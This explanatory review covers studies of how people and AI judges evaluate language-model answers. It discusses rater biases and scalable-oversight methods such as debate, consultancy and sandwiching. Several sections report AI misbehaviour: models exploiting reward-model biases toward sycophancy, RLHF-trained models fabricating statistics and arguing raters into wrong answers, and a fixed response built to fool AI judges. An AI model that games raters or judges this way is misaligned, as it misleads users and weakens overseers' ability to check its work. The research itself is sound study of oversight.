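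Voters' mistakes in an arena make its ranking slightly less accurate, but a chatbot in training learns to exploit mistakes that many raters share. Suppose labellers prefer a confident answer with an invented statistic to a plainer, true answer in 58% of comparisons. The usual reward model relies on the same Bradley–Terry curve as Arena's ranking, so it will score the answer with the invented statistic slightly higher, and training will push the chatbot towards inventing statistics. Anthropic describes exploiting biases in reward models as a known issue in frontier models that contributes to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

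To find out what labellers miss, researchers need pairs in which they already know which answer is worse.

### Weak stories, alone and side by side

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) used stories by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the worse option. The better option was stories by people, taken from a writing forum on Reddit, and GPT-2 wrote from the same 200 prompts. Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had good records on the site.

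| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human stories | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers who saw both together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

(The ranges come from three groups of workers who rated the human stories on different days.)

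Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them about as highly as other workers scored human-written ones. When workers saw both stories for a prompt, they scored GPT-2's clearly lower. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who read one incoherent story after another become more generous.

The three English teachers told GPT-2's stories from human ones without seeing them side by side. But each teacher had rated all 200 human stories a week before starting on GPT-2's, so they could compare from memory, which the separate groups of crowd workers couldn't do. Some of the teachers' advantage may come from this study design rather than their expertise. The teachers did spend longer on GPT-2's stories, though, 87 seconds each compared with 70 for the human ones, because they were trying to work out what the author had meant. The crowd workers sped up, from 135 seconds to 92. Across the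 experiments, about 42% of the crowd's ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. The teachers cost $187.50 per 200 stories and the crowd $144.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) also found that the form of the question matters. Ninety crowd workers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Based on the models' sizes and earlier research, the experimenters expected five results, such as that workers would prefer each model to the next smallest. When workers rated stories out of five, only two of the expected results appeared, and the largest model scored significantly higher than the human writers. The experimenters also asked workers to read five stories from each source and then estimate the chance that one source was a better writer than another. These estimates produced all five expected results.

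Preference labelling already puts answers side by side, which should help raters notice incoherence. It helps less with false facts, because a rater who doesn't know the date of a battle can't tell which of two dates is right by comparing them.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023 several research groups trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitation models. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

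On automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitation models did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model, like ChatGPT, gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

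The 70% is only slightly above what guessing would produce. Workers could prefer either answer or call them equal, so choosing at random would rate the imitation "equal or better" two thirds of the time. The workers can't all have been guessing, because they gave higher ratings to imitations built on larger models. But without a weak baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 70% came from guessing and how much from admiration of the style. Gudibande and colleagues also didn't check every answer for errors, so on some of the 255 prompts the imitation may really have been as good.

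### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew what was wrong with each answer. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors of varying severity, and some had the spelling or grammar of a language learner. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. Wu and Aji then checked and edited the answers by hand. A minor factual error was typically an invented name or a wrong number. Major errors included bad advice, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

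The raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country (the "experts"), and two AI models. The table converts Wu and Aji's Elo scores into the expected share of contests that the correct 100-word answer wins against other versions, counting a tie as half a win.

| Opponent of the correct 100-word answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
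|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Grammatical errors, facts correct | 61% | 58% | 98% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% |

The crowd workers barely favoured the correct answer over one with several major errors, and they penalised answers more for being short than for being false. Their scores imply that they would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, whereas the experts would choose the correct one 69% of the time.

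Guessing could explain part of the crowd's poor results. At most, they preferred one answer to another about 73% of the time, when comparing the correct 100-word answer with a short ungrammatical one, so up to 55% of their verdicts could have been guesses. If that many were, the attentive workers would have preferred the correct answer to the one with major errors about 70% of the time, which is closer to the experts' 83%. But guessing can't explain why the crowd preferred the long false answer to the short true one.

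Wu and Aji asked the crowd workers about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, to test whether they had noticed the errors but valued detail more. On accuracy, the workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, which is practically a tie. Apparently they had either not noticed the errors or not looked for them.

The experts did much better on major errors, but they hardly reacted when a single name or number was wrong. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, which leaves little time to look things up. They also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, too few to tell 54% from an even split.

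### Confident wording

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes research by Clark and colleagues which found that crowd workers tend to judge generated text more by its form than its content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested one aspect of form, how confident an answer sounds.

One group of crowd workers marked specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, while another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and much more than factual errors did.

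The experimenters then gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Because the instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, the experimenters checked 300 of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the experimenters had found fewer.

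The experimenters knew what they were testing when they did their own checking, and acknowledged that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Assertive answers received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

If raters reward confident falsehoods, RLHF might teach a model to produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model's answers after RLHF with a baseline of its answers before RLHF.

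In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the full passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Participants earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which version of the model had produced the answer.

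For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had mostly run a few simple tests of their own.

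| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Raters approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

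The raters do not seem to have become lazier. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Guessing also does not explain the reading results well, since raters choosing at random would accept about half of the wrong answers, and these raters accepted 65% to 70%. The trained models persuaded them, having learned to fabricate convincing evidence, including statistics, and to argue consistently, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test a rater thought of.

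Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the paper's claim that ordinary RLHF produced this behaviour. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report serious faults in the code for the reading task. The software cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and was rewarded for sounding correct instead. When the critics ran the original code, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

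The critics then repeated the training that used Arena votes, with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages can't fully explain the original result. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of its problem descriptions.

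*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues defending their design. They argued that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check long documents. This reasonably describes hurried labelling, but their original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as standard practice.

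The critique weakens the claim about training much more than the claim about raters. The freelancers had the full passage and money at stake, yet they accepted wrong answers more often when those answers were better argued. This holds however the model learned to argue. The critics did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how raters would respond to the model that reached 72%. That model would give fewer wrong answers, but those might be just as persuasive.

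### Questions with known answers

Organisers of labelling projects often try to catch bad raters by mixing in *known-answer items*, questions whose correct label they already know. The translation researchers did much the same when they hid damaged translations among real ones.

*COMPASS* (2022), a paper on a writing tool for novelists, describes an experiment in which Ippolito and colleagues used one question in every eleven to test whether crowd workers would reject a fluent but wrong answer. The workers did little better than chance on these questions. This result is a clear reason to doubt their other answers, though a good result would be harder to interpret.

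For the DIVE dataset, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?*, 637 people from 30 demographic groups judged whether AI-generated images were harmful. Each rater saw about 50 images with the prompts that produced them. They also saw five harmless pairs, such as a picture of an Irish dog with the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog", which they were supposed to mark "Not at all harmful".

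A rater who presses "Not at all harmful" every time will pass all five checks. To catch this, Rastogi and colleagues also reviewed the work of anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times, worked unusually fast or left very few comments. Checks that use harmless images measure only how often raters see harm where there is none. Measuring how often they miss harm requires plainly harmful images. DIVE contains 55 pairs that all six people who had judged them for an earlier project considered unsafe, but using these as checks would have been awkward because the dataset exists to record honest disagreement about harm.

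Checks in both directions can still be too easy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two answers with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so at most about 6% of these verdicts can have been guesses. Yet crowd workers in the same study missed many factual errors. The raters also marked the mismatched answers as less factual, although an answer to a different prompt can still be accurate. Their bad impression of these answers probably led them to see other faults too.

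More recently, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found a similar gap with a skilled rater and a current model. A person with a software-engineering background and Claude Opus 5.5 separately read records of 40 tasks that an AI agent had attempted. Thirty attempts had failed, and the raters had to find the step responsible. The other ten had succeeded and served as decoys. Neither rater knew which attempts had failed. Both passed the check by not blaming a step in the successful attempts, but in the failed ones they mostly picked steps where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or did not change. With only one human rater, the study can't show how common this is among experts, but it shows that a careful reader can pass the known-answer items and still be poor at the real task.

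Today's raters also have more to check than the crowd workers of 2023, who read a paragraph or two. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that thoroughly reviewing a single chatbot conversation can require extensive research and is often feasible only with AI help. The project began with people reading conversations, guided by an AI model's labels, and later used two AI models as its main annotators.

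### Automated judges

AI raters avoid some of people's weaknesses but have others. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 was much better than the crowd at detecting false facts. Unlike the experts, however, it ranked answers with bad grammar below answers with several major factual errors. It also ranked a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, and sometimes it identified major errors but still chose the false answer.

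In 2024, researchers demonstrated a more extreme failure. A program could score highly on popular automatic benchmarks by giving every question the same response, which was designed to confuse the AI model acting as judge and made no attempt to answer anything.

Hosking and colleagues came close to testing a fixed response on people when they showed raters mismatched answers. Like a fixed response, these answers were unrelated to the question, and raters almost always marked them down. The comparison isn't exact, because the mismatched answers were ordinary prose with no trick aimed at the reader. A fixed response designed to fool people would need a different kind of trick, perhaps the flattery and vague authority that worked for Dr Fox.

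## What should AI debate be compared with?

The freelancers in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues heard from only one AI, and they accepted many wrong answers because it argued well. In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI argues for the opposite answer and tries to expose flaws in the first one's case. A judge who knows less than either AI reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

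Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Most experiments test whether judges who see a debate choose the right answer more often than judges who don't, without training an AI to debate. The result depends heavily on what the other judges see instead.

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What it reveals about the judge |
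|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Only the question and the possible answers | Prior knowledge |
| Consultancy | One AI arguing for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time | Persuadability: how often the judge believes a right consultant and a wrong one |
| Open consultancy | One AI arguing for the answer it has chosen | Whether the judge notices when a usually reliable AI is wrong |
| One argument for each side | Two opposing cases without replies | Benefit from hearing both sides, apart from any benefit of rebuttals |

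### Arguments that added nothing

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debates with one argument for each side, written by people instead of AIs. Freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argued for the right or the wrong answer to a question about the plot. They supported each argument with up to three quotes. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds to pick an answer, too little time to read the story. They saw the story alone, with the quotes, or with both the quotes and the arguments.

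In the study by Parrish and colleagues, participants did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotes. Adding the arguments did not help. If the study had compared the story, quotes and arguments together only with the story alone, the arguments would have seemed to work, even though the quotes produced the gain.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments because real debaters also answer each other. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers and had up to five minutes for each verdict. On the questions they answered, they were right 81% of the time with quotes alone and 78% with quotes, arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the scoring gave them more reason to abstain if unsure, they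 were right 83% of the time either way. The judges could look through the story themselves, so the debaters could tell them little that they couldn't find out on their own.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) widened the gap in knowledge by hiding the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and short verified quotes. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Before reading any arguments, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They had almost no prior knowledge, so a judge working alone would have been right about half the time.

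The same paper introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which training rewards answers that merely sound true. The consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues for the other side.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and the experimenters used the one that an AI model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges had passed a trial phase. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so debate judges did not have more to read.

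| Who argued | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In the second row, debate has no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 only 13%. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was lying than when it was telling the truth, perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. Consultancy is a harder baseline to beat when the consultant is bad at deception, so debate's lead can grow simply because consultants get better at it.

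Michael and colleagues also scored judges on the odds they gave, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes and a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who said "50–50" and left at once would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people, but ranged from −1.24 to −1.16 for the other three setups. Judges in those three setups chose the right answer 74% to 80% of the time, but on average they would have scored higher by saying "50–50" at once.

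In Khan and colleagues' study, debate judges did about as well as people who had read the whole story. Those readers scored 89% in earlier research, on a slightly harder set of questions. The judges' result is impressive, but it depends on software that marked which quotes really came from the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge would have no way to know.

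### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people are more likely to have views on than the plot of an obscure story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims, such as one about how well homemade masks work, were true. They did this before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either a pair of debaters or a single consultant. Their first answers served as the judge-alone baseline.

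Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate's lead was largest among people with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was 15 points higher after debates than after consultancies. Debate had raised their accuracy by only 7 points, and most of the rest of the lead came from consultancy lowering it by 7.5 points. For sceptics, accuracy rose by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy, and debate's lead was not statistically significant.

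Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancies by whether the consultant was right, which lets us measure how easily judges were persuaded. Judges ended up siding with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. A consultant who argued against a judge's correct first answer changed the judge's mind about half the time.

Consultancy's accuracy also depends heavily on the 50/50 rule. If consultants had been right 70% of the time and judges had responded to them in the same way, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1%. If consultants had been right 90% of the time, it would have reached about 79%.

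Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technological topics on which most people have weaker opinions. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 debate judges and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 consultancy judges. Only the improvement with debate was statistically significant.

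The unequal starting points make these results hard to compare. The debate judges' first answers were less accurate than coin flips, so flipping a coin for their second answers would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy judges', a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Most of the initial difference came from people who held a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among these people, 9 out of 45 in the debate group chose the right statement at first, compared with 12 out of 32 in the consultancy group.

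The individual changes of mind are more convincing. Of the 54 debate judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, but only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. If the judges had flipped coins, about half of each group would have switched. In the consultancies, 16 of the 39 judges who were wrong at first switched, and so did 18 of the 41 who were right, so hearing from a consultant was about as likely to mislead a judge as to correct one.

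Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before taking part in group discussions. Carro and colleagues report them as two groups, neither of which improved significantly on its own, but taken together they began at 51.3%, level with the consultancy judges, and reached 59.1% after the debate. The gain from debate is therefore more plausibly about eight points than the sixteen in the main comparison.

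Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues had a group that answered twice without reading anything in between. Some judges may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think. Carro and colleagues' two protocols also differed in format as well as the number of sides, because consultancy judges held a live conversation while debate judges read a finished transcript.

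### When the judge is also an AI

Researchers often use a weaker AI as a cheap substitute for a human judge. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. It clearly outperformed the judge alone only where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and even then the weakest judge did not benefit. On the other tasks, its advantage over the judge alone was small or absent. Where there was an article, judges did best when they read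 it themselves. Kenton and colleagues therefore called debate's advantage over consultancy encouraging but said consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

They also shortened the debates from three rounds to one, which made no significant difference. Counter-arguments did not help Parrish and colleagues' human judges either. Together, these results suggest that when debate helps, it may be mainly because judges hear both sides, rather than because the debaters answer each other. None of the human experiments that found a benefit tested this directly by comparing a full debate with one argument for each side.

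The AI judges of 2026 often know the answers already. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. With a consultant, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell significantly, from 84% to 77%. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore worth measuring the debaters' own accuracy as well as the judge's. If the two are equal, debate may have failed only because the debaters knew no more than the judge.

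### The weak baseline problem

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call the difficulty of finding a fair comparison the *weak baseline problem*. A judge working alone usually has less information than one who reads a debate. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% without seeing any of the story and 88% with debates. The rise shows that the debates conveyed useful information, but a plain summary by an honest AI might have done the same.

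In consultancy, the judge hears from a single informed AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas in debate someone always argues for the right one. If judges do better with debate, that shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side chosen at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this worth knowing, but it doesn't help researchers choose between debate and other serious methods of oversight.

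Accuracy can also reward a method that involves no oversight. Suppose the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it, an arrangement that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who trusted it blindly would also be right more than 90% of the time, and could outscore a judge who weighed the arguments of two debaters. But the same judge would accept every lie if the AI began to lie. (The accuracy of always accepting the model's answer is the *deference baseline*, which matters in the oversight studies by Recchia and colleagues.)

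Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the *agent score difference* instead, which is how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Suppose a judge who hears an AI defend the true answer gives that answer a probability of 0.8. When the AI defends the false answer, the judge gives the false answer 0.6. The agent score difference, using natural logarithms, is

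log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29

The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. This judge tends to believe whoever is speaking but believes the truth a little more readily, so an honest AI scores slightly higher than a lying one. A judge who always trusts the AI gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero and training would not favor the truth.

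The consultancy judges in Rahman and colleagues' study happened to behave much like the judge in this example. The table treats the share of verdicts in an AI's favour as a probability.

| Setup | Truthful AI believed | Lying AI believed | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusting the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.29 |
| Judges' first answers | 62.3% | 37.7% | 0.50 |
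| Debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 0.85 |

(The third row is for a hypothetical AI that is rewarded for matching what the judge already believes.) By this measure, an AI has less reason to be honest in consultancy than it would if the judge ignored its arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same order in a small experiment with an AI judge and 100 mathematics questions, where debate did best and consultancy did worse than the judge alone.

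The new measure is closer to the old one than it looks. For that experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a formula that equals twice the plain difference between the two probabilities. It ranks methods in the same order as the average probability that judges give the true answer when the AI is right half the time, because a higher average always means a larger difference. In the example, the judge gives the truth 0.8 when the consultant is honest and 0.4 when the consultant lies, an average of 0.6. A consultant who is wrong half the time is therefore a good way to measure how well a judge tells truth from lies, but it is a mistake to treat that consultant as the best alternative to debate.

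### Should the AI choose its own side?

A stronger alternative is to let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Fabien Roger argued for this in a 2024 forum post, *Open consultancy*. In his proposal, developers train an AI to pick an answer and argue for it as convincingly as possible, and they reward the AI according to how strongly a non-expert believes that answer. For new questions, they use whatever answer the AI picks.

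Open consultancy seems reckless if the AI may be dishonest. Roger replies that if true answers are easier to defend, even a scheming AI will earn the most reward by defending them. If false answers are easier to defend, open consultancy will fail, but he argues that ordinary consultancy would then be no better than a random choice.

Roger also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge is so erratic that the verdict on any one debate is almost random, although true arguments are slightly more convincing on average. Debate would be right barely more than half the time. An open consultant that could not predict the judge's whims would always do best to choose the true answer, so open consultancy would always be right. In another, the question requires a long calculation. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result, while a debater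 who must defend an assigned answer has little reason to do a calculation that may prove it wrong. Roger concluded that anyone studying debate should check that it improves on open consultancy.

Debate researchers replied in the comments. One who had run consultancy experiments explained that the 50/50 rule was meant to make the methods comparable, and that nobody intended to use such a consultant in practice. If an AI is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room for supervision to improve the score. Starting both methods at 50% isolates the information that each one adds. This researcher thought open consultancy was a good baseline, but said it should be compared with "open" debate, in which the AI also chooses its answer and then defends it against the next most likely one.

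Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy was useful as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. For people who want the best way to use an untrustworthy expert, he still preferred the strongest available alternative. Both positions are reasonable, since the 50/50 rule suits an experiment on what the debate itself contributes, while open consultancy suits a decision about which method to adopt.

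Another commenter challenged Roger's assumption that an argument is equally convincing in any setting. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another day, a plausible proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both and can accept only one. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work worse than debate for very intelligent AIs, but thought only experiments could show when the difference begins to matter.

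Kenton and colleagues compared the open versions using AI judges. They selected existing transcripts in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have given by itself. On questions with a hidden article, that answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. When the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges usually agreed with a consultant but caught the mistake much more often in a debate. Roger gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on questions about hidden stories. The experiment does not settle this prediction, because Kenton and colleagues did not train the AIs to be convincing.

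## Do people overseeing a stronger model do better than simply trusting it?

Someone who asks a chatbot a question normally gets the model's own answer, as in open consultancy, rather than one an experimenter assigned. The easiest response is to accept it. Oversight takes time and money, so it should at least produce better verdicts than accepting every answer.

### Sandwiching

Oversight of a model that knows more than anyone is hard to test, because nobody can check the results. *Sandwiching* avoids this problem by using a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions without help from the experts, who then check the answers. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would assess it.

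Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried it with a chatbot built by Anthropic on two tasks, using questions with known answers in place of experts. One task was MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other used long stories like those in the debate experiments, with a five-minute limit per question so that nobody could read the whole story.

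| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, reasoning first | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The expert score is a rough ceiling. The deference baseline is the model-alone score, which people would match by always accepting the model's answer. That score depends on how the model is prompted. In the third row, the model reasoned through each question twenty times, and software picked the best attempt. That row is the fairer comparison because participants could also ask the model to reason step by step. Participants still scored about ten points higher.

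The experiment was small, with five people working on each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group for doing too well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Someone who outscores the model by that much isn't a non-expert, so the exclusion is defensible, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody overseeing a superhuman model would. They were overconfident too, getting 81% right on the exam questions where their pooled votes implied 99% confidence.

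### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants described cross-examining the model carefully, such as by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested that some of the gain on the exam questions could have come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

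A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If they hand the rest to a model that gets 57% of those right, their score will be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755

which is almost exactly what the participants scored, without any scrutiny of the model. The calculation is generous in one respect, because the questions people don't know are probably harder for the model too. But it also assumes that people ask directly, and the model did better when it reasoned first.

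The evidence from the transcripts is weaker. The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and were most accurate when they sent none. This fits the simple strategy, but people also talk longer about hard questions, which would produce the same pattern.

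There was no such pattern for the stories, where participants checked the model by asking it for quotes and searching the text for them. The rough calculation gives 72% for the stories and participants scored 77%, but four people are too few for that gap to mean much.

Combining a user's partial knowledge with a model's is a sensible way to answer questions. But it will stop working as a method of oversight once the model has all the knowledge its users have, because they will have nothing to add.

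### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would help very little. They gave 192 people from Prolific four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

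Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned the model for as long as they liked. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The instructions recommended the techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. This was significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. A study that compared participants' assisted answers only with their unassisted ones would have reported a 16-point improvement as a success.

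Reading both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for people who had only the conversation). It did help when the model was wrong, as open debate had helped Kenton's AI judges. This finding was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

The model was wrong on one question for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer to that question. Flipping a coin would have produced about 96 right answers. The researchers read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from them. The other 12 included slips, one case of outside help and several in which the participant had learned nothing useful. By this count, questioning the model exposed about a fifth of its errors.

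### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. The people overseeing it follow 85% of its correct answers and override 30% of its errors. With two possible answers, overriding an error always gives the right answer, so their accuracy is

0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.71

Out of every 100 model answers, the overseers changed about 11 of the 75 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 7 or 8 of the 25 wrong ones, so they would have done better to accept every answer.

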